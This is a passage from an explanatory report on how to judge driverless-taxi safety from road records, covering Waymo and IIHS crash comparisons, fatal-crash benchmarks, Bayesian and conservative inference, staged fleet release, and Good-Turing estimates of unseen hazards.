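| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32.6 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 |

Waymo's table lists a 100% reduction for each of the last three. In Los Angeles, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would almost never have covered Waymo's mileage without a serious crash. In Atlanta, it would have had about a 15% chance of doing so.

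### Peer-reviewed and independent studies

Waymo's method has been peer-reviewed in studies covering fewer miles. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over the first 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types. They extended the work to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which divides crashes into eleven groups. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

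The 2026 data show the same pattern. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. They had 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes, which made up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. A careful driver can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

The extra mileage has mattered most for serious crashes. At today's benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, human drivers would have had about 12 serious crashes in 56.7 million miles. Even if Waymo had had none, the 95% interval would have included a reduction as small as 69%.

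The best check from outside the company comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The paper has been submitted to a journal but is still a preprint.

To account for under-reporting, they removed the Waymo crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported, instead of estimating how many human crashes were missing from police records. They read the companies' descriptions of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its doors. Two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case. They judged that 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies might have been reported.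 Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a human driver.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is based on 14 crashes and has a 95% interval of 68% to 89%. It is close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, even though the two methods handle unreported crashes in opposite ways.

Waymo's overall crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin result comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times as high. In San Francisco, Waymo had 25 crashes where human drivers would have had about 38, which is consistent with a reduction of between 4% and 58%. The reduction in injury crashes varied less, at 81% in Phoenix, 77% in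 Los Angeles and 76% in San Francisco, although some of these figures come from only a few crashes.

### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo's data give San Francisco the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, at 90%. The two studies' human injury rates, in crashed vehicles per million miles, explain much of the disagreement:

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without the under-reporting correction | Human rate in Teoh and colleagues |
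|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

Without the correction, the two studies have almost the same benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 3.6 times as high as the one Teoh and colleagues used. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its taxis drive, and dense districts generally have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places across the bay, and acknowledge that this does not match where Waymo operated. Waymo's choice is probably closer to right, but the gap shows how much a result can depend on the adjustment for location.

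This matters because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers. If Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes there were also 3.6 times too high, the expected total would fall to about 34, and three crashes would be a reduction of 91%, with an interval of 74% to 98%. The percentage is therefore less certain than Waymo's interval suggests, but the reduction remains large.

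Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate below this average doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe", since it compares the cars with how people actually drive rather than how well they could. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its taxis change the risk on the roads as they are. A crash rate for sober, attentive drivers would also be hard to calculate, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

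Some critics similarly argue that comparing new vehicles full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested this in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The age of the cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference, although Waymo helped to carry out this study too.

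The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but official mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo cannot match its night driving to that of human drivers. If its taxis do more of their driving at night than other cars, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's real advantage is larger than it appears. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. The taxis may drive more at night or handle darkness less well, and mileage by hour is needed to tell which.

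### Company data, empty cars and remote assistance

Waymo employees wrote most of the research and supplied the mileage. Quartz reports that critics have therefore called for more independent evaluations. Several things limit how far the company could mislead people. Federal rules require it to report crashes, the regulator can investigate gaps, and anyone can download the list of crashes and repeat the calculation. Teoh and colleagues did their own classification, but they still relied on Waymo's mileage because the government does not collect mileage data. For overstated mileage to account for the entire 82% reduction in injury crashes, Waymo would have to claim more than five times the miles it actually drove.

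According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary figures like Waymo's can serve as public relations and play down edge cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. His objection bears on premise 4 of the argument from track record, that the counted failures are the ones that matter, but it doesn't cast doubt on the injury counts.

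Waymo's cars often drive with nobody inside to be injured, but this accounts for only a small part of their advantage in injury crashes. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars were empty. Only 19% of those crashes involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of the crashes in which the car was occupied. If the empty cars had matched the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 crashes with a known or possible injury rather than 21. Raising Waymo's injury rate in the same proportion would reduce its advantage from 81% to roughly 74%. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

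The record is evidence about Waymo's cars together with the people who assist them remotely. When a car encounters a confusing situation, it can request more information from a human agent. Waymo says that an outside audit found this programme in line with industry practice. The help does not bias the crash rate, since the crashes and miles are real either way. But the record would not justify trusting the same software with fewer agents, or with agents who respond more slowly.

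### Why the record does not settle deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes. It says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it includes deaths in the category of serious injury or worse. To prepare for a later comparison, its researchers have published fatal crash rates for the 50 most populous American urban areas in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues).

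The IIHS data give a rough benchmark for the cities where Waymo operated. Human drivers there were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate is about twice Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09, partly because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes rather than deaths, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. At this rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

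But 2.2 is probably too high for streets like those Waymo drives on. At least 37% of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened on roads with speed limits of 45 miles per hour or more, compared with 6% of Waymo's. Crashes on faster roads tend to be deadlier. The table below therefore also shows results for a benchmark half as high, a value assumed for illustration. The last two rows come from exact Poisson calculations, because the formula in the previous section is unreliable for large improvements.

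| What the fleet must show with 95% confidence | Benchmark of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles | Benchmark of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, given no fatal crashes | 136 million miles | 272 million miles |
| The same, given one fatal crash | 215 million miles | 430 million miles |
| Its rate is below the human rate, if the true rate is 80% lower (80% power) | 286 million miles | 571 million miles |
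| Its rate is below the human rate, if the true rate is 50% lower (80% power) | 880 million miles | 1.8 billion miles |

Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. According to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him and drove away. A human driver might well have been unable to prevent this, but a fair comparison has to count it because the benchmark for human drivers also includes crashes that weren't their fault.

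If this was the only fatal crash in the record, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's fatal-crash rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is below the higher benchmark but above the lower one. If all three serious crashes were fatal, the bound is about 2.9, which is above both. Whether the bound falls below the benchmark therefore depends on how many of the three crashes were fatal and on the choice of benchmark, which could reasonably differ by a factor of two.

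Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is large enough to be good evidence that deaths fall too, as the previous section explains, but its fatal crashes are still too few to confirm this directly. At 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would need about another year and a half to reach 571 million miles and more than seven years to reach 1.8 billion.

### What public data show about other operators

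No other American operator has a public record comparable to Waymo's. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate how often other companies' cars crash.

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 crashes of Cruise's driverless cars that people might have reported to the police, and 64 of Waymo's. The company reports listed a serious injury in two of Cruise's crashes and two of Waymo's. Waymo's two happened over about 50 million miles, but there is no matching total for Cruise, so its rate cannot be calculated.

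*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found partial mileage for Cruise in filings with California regulators. In San Francisco, Cruise had reported about 750,000 driverless miles and Waymo about a million, and Cruise had more crashes per mile. Those crashes included very minor ones, which are common enough to compare over such distances, but serious crashes are too rare. At Waymo's benchmark rate for San Francisco, human drivers would have about 0.3 serious crashes in 750,000 miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have a 75% chance of having none.

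The IIHS data include 10 crashes involving Zoox, another driverless-taxi developer, that human drivers might have reported. Some of these happened with a human supervisor in the car. There are no public mileage figures for Zoox, so researchers can't calculate its crash rate from public data. They can still compare the types of crashes that such companies have, which doesn't require mileage, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this for every company that files federal reports. This comparison can show that a fleet has an unusually large share of one type of crash, but a fleet could have the same mix of crashes as human drivers and still crash ten times as often.

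Even if small operators published their mileage, they could make only weak claims about serious crashes. Waymo's overall benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is no worse than that, or about 23 million miles if it had one. A company with no serious crashes in its first million miles has shown very little, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have an 81% chance of the same result.

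## How confidence held before testing changes the result

An engineer who already had good reason to think a fleet was safe might find even a million miles without a serious crash reassuring. Bayesian statistics represents what people believed before a test as a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate. It then adjusts those probabilities according to how well each rate predicts the test results.

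### Two assessors and one record

Suppose a new taxi fleet either matches human drivers, at Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, or is ten times safer, at 0.021. The fleet drives 10 million miles without a serious crash. A fleet that matched human drivers would have a 12% chance of doing this, and the safer fleet would have an 81% chance.

An optimistic assessor was 90% confident before the test that the fleet was the safer kind. Of 100 fleets that looked equally promising to her, she would expect 90 to be the safer kind. About 73 of those would complete the distance without a serious crash, and so would about one of the other ten, so a pass should raise her confidence to 98%. A sceptical assessor began with 10% confidence. Of his 100 fleets, about 8 of the 10 safer ones would pass and so would about 11 of the other 90, so a pass should raise his confidence to 42%.

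The test changed both assessors' odds by the same factor:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this record if the fleet is safer ÷ chance if it is not)

To become 95% confident, the optimist needs about 4 million crash-free miles and the sceptic needs about 27 million, or roughly 6.6 times as many. Enough driving would bring them into agreement, but for deaths, which are much rarer than crashes, both distances would be about 19 times as long.

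*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes this kind of disagreement over the protection software for the Sizewell B reactor. The experts could not agree that the evidence about how engineers had built and checked the software gave enough confidence in a failure probability of one in 10,000. The regulators accepted the weaker figure of one in 1,000 on the same kind of evidence, and extensive testing after the reactor was licensed supported that figure.

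### Conservative Bayesian inference

A fleet can have any failure rate, so a complete prior has to cover every possible rate, and few people can provide one honestly. Strigini and Povyakalo point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013) that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts in critical software see few systems and rarely learn their true failure rates.

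Analysts often avoid this problem by choosing a mathematically convenient curve, but its shape includes assumptions that nobody has defended. When testing produces few failures or none, those assumptions can determine the answer, whereas many failures would outweigh them.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied it to driverless cars in the following steps:

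1. The assessor chooses a claim to test, such as that a fleet's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.
2. The assessor states a belief that they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the fleet meets an engineering goal 100 times stricter than the human rate. They also state the lowest rate that is physically possible, here one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since tyres and engines sometimes fail.
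3. Among all the priors that fit these beliefs, the assessor finds the one that would leave the least confidence in the claim after the test.
4. The assessor updates that prior with the test results and reports the confidence it gives.

If nobody dies during the test, the least favourable prior puts all the belief on two rates. The 90% goes on the goal itself, the worst rate that still meets it. The other 10% goes just above the human rate, where the claim is only barely false. Doubts about a much deadlier fleet would be easier to overcome, because a long drive without a death would soon rule it out. After n miles without a death,

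confidence = 0.9 × e^(−gn) / (0.9 × e^(−gn) + 0.1 × e^(−hn))

where g is the goal and h is the human rate, both per mile. Confidence reaches 95% at 69 million miles, compared with the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. An assessor who began with only 10% confidence in the goal would need 476 million miles. By the same formula, one who began with 50% would need 273 million, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance.

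The shorter distance depends heavily on the assessor's confidence before testing. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so passing this test raises the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%. Anyone relying on this test must explain why they were already 90% sure that the fleet was 100 times safer than human drivers.

The stated belief also limits what testing can show. The method will never support a claim that the fleet's failure rate is below the engineering goal, however far the fleet drives, because the assessor gave no reason to expect a rate that low. Assessors who can defend more detailed beliefs get less pessimistic results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor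 specifies the prior more fully.

Before any testing, a small doubt can largely determine the estimated chance of failure. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000. If the expert is wrong, the system could fail every time, so the conservative estimate of the chance of failure on the next demand is about one in 100. The expert might think it cautious to treat one in 1,000 as certain, but justifying that figure would take more than 99.9% confidence in the original claim. Testing quickly improves the estimate, because a single success rules out a system that always fails.

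For the same reason, the least favourable prior depends on the question. An assessor who assumes that a faulty system always fails, which looks as pessimistic as possible, would be certain after one success that the system had no faults. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 extension of the work by Zhao and colleagues, warns that a prior chosen to be cautious about one measure of safety gives overoptimistic results for another.

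### When people die during the test

The method requires far more driving once somebody has died. Zhao and colleagues considered a fleet with 43 deaths, about the number expected in Kalra and Paddock's 5-billion-mile test. They asked how far it would have to drive to support, with 95% confidence, a claim that its true fatality rate was at least 20% below the human rate. Conservative inference requires 79 billion miles, starting from 90% confidence that the system meets the engineering goal. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that initially treats every failure probability as equally plausible requires 6.4 billion.

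The paper describes this as 10 to 20 times more than the other approaches, and its figures give 12 to 16 times. The comparison with Kalra and Paddock is not quite fair, because their 5 billion miles would show only that the fleet was safer than human drivers, not that it was at least 20% safer.

Much of the gap comes from the assumed physical limit of one death in 10¹⁵ miles. When nobody has died, the least favourable prior places the 90% belief at the engineering goal. After a death, it places this belief at the physical limit, where even one death would be almost impossible. The deaths are then strong evidence against the belief that the fleet met its goal, and restoring confidence takes far more miles. If the assessor instead set the limit at one death in 10¹² miles, the requirement would fall from 79 billion miles to about 45 billion.

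A single death similarly raises the distance needed to show that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion by the same formula. The classical test that allows one death needs 435 million. Zhao and colleagues defend this caution as serving public safety. But the result depends heavily on the physical limit, which has little to do with how well the car drives, so the method is much more useful for a clean early record than for a large fleet with known deaths.

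### The probability of perfection

An assessor may be able to defend the belief that a simple enough system contains no fault that could cause a dangerous failure. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, defines software as perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment. The probability of perfection, P, is the chance that a system meets this definition. P covers only design faults, so a perfect driving system could still be in a crash because of a burst tyre or a reckless driver.

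Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance that a system survives n demands as

P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^n

where q is its failure probability per demand if it does have a fault. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but P stays the same. However long the system runs, its chance of never failing cannot fall below P.

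Prior confidence that a system has no faults makes long predictions much easier to support. Suppose a system will face 10,000 demands over its lifetime, and its owner wants 90% confidence that it will never fail. The owner could show that it fails no more than about once in 100,000 demands, which by the rule of three takes about 300,000 test demands without a failure. Alternatively, the owner could show that P, the probability that the system has no faults, is at least 90%.

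A record of operation without failures strengthens the prediction further. Strigini and Povyakalo calculated the least favourable result by trying every possible value of q. The worst value is neither high nor very low, because a system with a high q would probably have failed already, and one with a very low q would probably survive the next period too. The table compares their formula with t₀ / (t₀ + t), which Littlewood and Strigini derived for an observer who knows almost nothing about the system beforehand.

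| Further operation, compared with the failure-free record | Chance of no failure, observer who knows almost nothing | Lowest chance if P is 50% | Lowest chance if P is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount | 50% | 83% | 97% |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 60% | 93% |
| 99 times as much | 1% | 52% | 91% |

Even a 50% probability of perfection makes a large difference, especially to long predictions.

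Rushby and colleagues think this could explain how aviation certification works. Good development practice cannot show the failure rate that regulators require, but it may support a high probability that the software has no dangerous faults.

Rushby and colleagues also argue that regulators could assess an aircraft type in stages instead of predicting its whole lifetime at once. The Airbus A320 family had flown more than 62 million flights, while tests before certification might amount to only about 1,000. A regulator could begin by asking for confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are in service, and then use that experience to support the next six. They present this as a hypothesis and propose testing it by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of requirements would ever fail because of the faults those requirements target.

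### Staged release

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned this idea into a method for deciding how fast a fleet may grow. The operator first chooses how confident it must be that the next stage will pass without a mishap. The probability of perfection, P, then determines how large that stage can be relative to all operation so far. For 90% confidence, P must be at least 67% for a stage as large as all previous operation, and at least 80% for a stage three times as large. For 95% confidence, P must be at least 82% and 90%, respectively.

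Nobody could defend being 80% confident that a driverless car for public roads is perfect, because its software is too complex and relies on machine learning. Bishop and colleagues therefore use a weaker belief in their example, on which the following plan is based. A company's test cars each cover 10,000 kilometres a month. Its assessor is 80% confident that the cars would cause no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres. Over a short enough period, a car that good is almost as unlikely to crash as a perfect one, so the same calculation applies approximately. The company wants 90% confidence that each stage will be free of accidents, so a stage can cover up to three times the distance already driven without one.

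| Stage | Record so far (car-months) | Size of stage (car-months) | Total afterwards (car-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| 5 | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The first stage has no earlier record to rely on and could have about a 20% chance of a mishap. The company should therefore keep a human supervisor in the car and count any accident the supervisor prevents as a mishap.

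The formula would allow 192 car-months in the fifth stage, but the plan stops at a total of 100 car-months. By then the cars have driven a million kilometres. Even if they are as safe as the assessor believes, there is about a 1% chance that they have caused an accident, and the approximation gets worse with further driving. To continue, the company needs new evidence that supports a lower accident rate.

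The company should write down its stopping rules before it starts:

- If the driving system causes a mishap, stop the release. The company can resume only after it has found the cause and made a new safety argument for the repaired system.
- Begin a larger stage only when the previous one has finished without a mishap.
- If the software or the driving conditions change, pause until the assessor has decided how much of the old record still applies.
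- Stop at 100 car-months unless there is new evidence.

Suppose the assessor is badly wrong and the cars cause a mishap once in every 10 car-months. They would have only a 20% chance of completing the first three stages, so the company would probably discover the problem within 16 car-months. If it had released 100 cars at once, it could expect about ten mishaps in the first month. Releasing the cars in stages reduces the number of people hurt by a bad design, but some people may still be hurt.

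A growing fleet also uses up its permitted operation quickly. In another example from Bishop and colleagues, a company runs five driverless industrial vehicles for two years without a mishap, giving a record of 120 vehicle-months. A 92% probability of perfection then supports another 600 vehicle-months with 95% confidence. Five vehicles would take ten years to use up those 600 vehicle-months, but if the company adds ten vehicles a month, they will last only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year extends this to about 15 months. As long as there are no mishaps, the record keeps growing and supports further operation.

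The rule against any mishap suits a small early fleet, or industrial vehicles that should never have one, but not a large taxi service. A fleet that causes one accident in 100 million kilometres on average has a 10% chance of causing one in its first 10 million and a 50% chance by about 70 million. Waymo's cars have already been in three serious crashes. Even if the driving system caused none of them, a fleet that large will eventually cause one, and the company needs a way to distinguish an acceptable number of failures from too many.

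### The objection that priors are subjective

A company that wants to release its cars has an incentive to say it is 90% confident in them. Nobody can measure this confidence the way they can measure miles or count crashes, so critics may prefer a method that doesn't use a prior.

People usually assume a prior without noticing when they interpret the result of a method that doesn't state one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* finds that Kalra and Paddock's distances match, to within a mile, those from a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Someone who takes 275 million miles without a death to mean that the fleet has a 95% chance of being as safe as human drivers is therefore reasoning as if they had started with this prior. Nobody believes this prior about a car that a company is about to test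 on public roads, since it implies that, before the test, the fleet had an even chance of killing someone on more than half of its miles and only about a one in 92 million chance of matching human drivers.

The classical calculation avoids a prior if people interpret it strictly, as a measure of how often an unsafe fleet would pass the test. A regulator can use this to choose a test, but a passenger can't learn from it alone how likely the fleet that passed is to be safe.

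A prior that looks neutral, or even very pessimistic, is not necessarily cautious. Strigini and Povyakalo consider an assessor who gives some probability to perfection and otherwise treats all failure probabilities as equally plausible. Under this prior, a faulty system would fail on half of its demands on average, so it would almost certainly fail early in a test. The assessor would therefore take survival as strong evidence of perfection. If the assessor initially gives perfection a 50% probability and the system survives 1,000 demands, the assessor should be 99.95% confident that it will survive another 1,000. The least favourable prior with the same probability of perfection gives only 83%.

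These replies show that people need a prior, but not that any particular prior is right. Conservative inference makes the disagreement easier to examine by narrowing it to one or two numbers. If a company claims 90% confidence that its fleet is 100 times safer than human drivers and a regulator accepts only 70%, the fleet must drive 194 million miles without a death instead of 69 million. The company can then drive further or produce better evidence for its prior.

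That evidence has to come mostly from the car's design and earlier checks, since the fleet has not yet built up a record. Inspecting the software can raise an assessor's confidence that the fleet meets its goal or that a component has no dangerous faults, even though it adds no miles to the record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests starting from the share of similarly verified earlier systems that turned out to have no such faults. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that this information is not widely available, although some companies may have it in their own records.

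A simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when lidar detects a fixed obstacle ahead, is easier to verify than the rest of the car. Bishop and colleagues think such monitors could support a high probability of perfection for vehicles in factories and mines. Dangers in city traffic can be too complicated for a simple monitor to recognise or avoid. Zhao and colleagues concluded that justifying strong enough priors for driverless cars "remains an unsolved problem".

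## Hazards that have not yet occurred

A taxi fleet would eventually meet dangers missing from its record even if its streets, weather and software never changed. Some would be rare events of a kind engineers already know about. Waymo researchers, for example, picked 11 rare kinds of scene out of 6.4 million miles of driving logs, including flocks of birds crossing the road and motorcycles out of control. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these scenes made up 0.03% of the data. But once engineers have listed such an event, they can stage it on a track or in simulation as often as they like.

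Koopman (2018) points out in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that track tests and simulations cover only what engineers thought to include. They therefore miss any kind of hazard that nobody has thought of. Driving on public roads can reveal such hazards, but only if they occur during the test.

### Edge cases

An edge case is an unusual situation that a system may handle badly even though it handles ordinary ones well. What counts as unusual depends on the system. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, applies the term to anything missing or under-represented in a car's training data, however common it is on the street. His team tested a vision system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

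Other people use "edge case" only for rare situations. Tech Brew (2026) reports that many robotaxi mishaps, such as Waymo's trouble with school buses, don't count as edge cases because the situations are fairly common. By Koopman's definition, a school bus is an edge case for any car that has learned too little about school buses. He objects to companies using the term to suggest that a failure is too rare to matter.

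An edge case can also be a new combination of familiar things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. The car has to wait longer if the person is a road worker holding the pole, because it can't go until the worker turns the sign round. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. Twenty features that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations, so nobody can list and test them all.

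### Ten kinds of failure or ten thousand

Two hypothetical fleets each fail once per 100,000 miles. One has 10 kinds of failure, each occurring once per million miles. The other has 10,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. Two failures count as the same kind if a single repair would prevent both.

After 100 million miles, each fleet has had about 1,000 failures. The chance that a particular kind has appeared by then is

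1 − e^(−rn)

where r is how often that kind occurs per mile and n is the number of miles. In the fleet with 10 kinds, each has appeared about 100 times, so engineers have seen them all. In the fleet with 10,000 kinds, each has had only a 9.5% chance of appearing, so engineers have seen about 950.

If the engineers successfully repair every kind of failure they have seen, the fleet with 10 kinds stops failing. The other fleet still has more than 9,000 kinds, and its failure rate falls by less than a tenth, to about one per 110,000 miles.

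Real hazards probably vary in frequency. The last column of the table shows a third fleet, which also starts with one failure per 100,000 miles. It has 2 kinds of failure that each occur once per million miles, 20 that each occur once per 10 million, 200 once per 100 million, 2,000 once per billion and 20,000 once per 10 billion. Each of these five groups causes a fifth of the fleet's failures.

| Miles driven before repairing every kind of failure seen | Failure rate remaining, 10 kinds | Failure rate remaining, 10,000 equally rare kinds | Failure rate remaining, mixed kinds |
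|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | almost none | 99% | 65% |
| 100 million | none | 90% | 45% |
| 1 billion | none | 37% | 25% |

The mixed fleet improves quickly at first because its engineers soon see the most common kinds of failure. After that, removing each further fifth of the original failure rate takes about ten times as much driving as removing the previous fifth.

Koopman made this argument in 2018 with larger numbers. He compared two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles. The first car's surprises come in 100 kinds, so a test of a billion miles reveals each kind about ten times. The second car's come in 100,000 kinds, so the same test reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. He calls the second pattern heavy-tailed, meaning that a huge number of individually rare events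 together make up much of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that developers may never reach acceptable safety by fixing the failures they find in road tests, and that cars also need to detect when a situation is unfamiliar.

Nobody has measured how heavy the tail is for driverless cars, and in his 2018 slides Koopman put a question mark beside the claim that it is heavy. He now says that companies have found too many edge cases to catch them all. He also warns that fixes can fail, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Companies therefore depend on remote staff, but a car has to detect that it needs help, and Koopman says machine learning tends to be overconfident in edge cases.

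### The Good-Turing estimate

The total number of failures can't tell the fleet with 10 kinds from the fleet with 10,000, since both have had about 1,000. The difference shows in how often failures repeat. In the fleet with 10,000 kinds, about 905 of the 950 kinds seen so far have appeared exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to use this information in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

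chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases

This works because, if the record is shuffled, the last case is of a new kind only if that kind appears exactly once in the whole record. The chance that the last case is new therefore equals the share of cases whose kind appears only once. If conditions stay the same, the next case to occur has almost the same chance of being new.

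The estimate for the fleet with 10,000 kinds of failure is 905 ÷ 1,000, so about nine in ten of its next failures will be of a kind engineers haven't seen. The estimate for the fleet with 10 kinds is zero.

Engineers can also apply the estimate to all trips, including those where nothing went wrong. Suppose a company sorts a million trips into kinds and finds 40 kinds that occurred only once. The chance that the next trip is of a new kind is about 40 in a million. Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). At 500,000 trips a week, the company in this example should expect about 20 of a kind missing from its record. Its cars may handle most of those trips well, but the record contains no direct evidence that they will.

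The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts its trips. If it groups floods, ice and fog as "bad weather", it might find only 4 kinds that occurred once, which implies 2 trips of a new kind each week. If it separates floods by depth, road speed and time of day, and divides other hazards as finely, it might find 400, which implies 200 a week. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the same effect in recordings from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Each refinement raised the share of data in kinds with few recordings. With even finer sorting, the paper estimates that 95% of what such a device would meet in use belongs to kinds recorded fewer than five times.

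The estimate is not very informative about the system if failures are sorted too finely or too coarsely. The chance of a new kind never falls if every failure counts as unique, and nothing is new after the first failure if they all count as one kind. Failures should therefore be grouped by the repairs that would prevent them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the existing safeguards would not have prevented it.

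A company might also keep testing until new kinds of hazard become rare enough. If it decides in advance to make a million more trips and meets no new kind of hazard, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the chance of meeting one on the next trip is below 3 in a million. But this guarantee no longer holds if the company keeps checking the results and stops after a long run without a new hazard.

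Li and colleagues solve this problem with an imaginary gambler who bets that new kinds of failure have become rarer than a chosen limit. The gambler loses money when a new kind appears and gains a little when one doesn't. If new kinds are more common than the limit, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The developer can therefore check after every trial and stop once the stake has grown 20-fold.

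Researchers tested a statistical method for estimating how often new kinds of failure will appear, using records of about 5,000 sessions with coding agents, which are AI programs that write software. A language model identified the failures, and the researchers grouped them into 538 kinds. The method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show that fewer than one session in ten would contain a new kind of failure. The researchers drew repeatedly from the same collection of sessions, so no kind outside the 538 could appear. The experiment is good evidence that the method works, but it probably understates the variety of failures in real use.

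### Unknown hazards in ISO 21448

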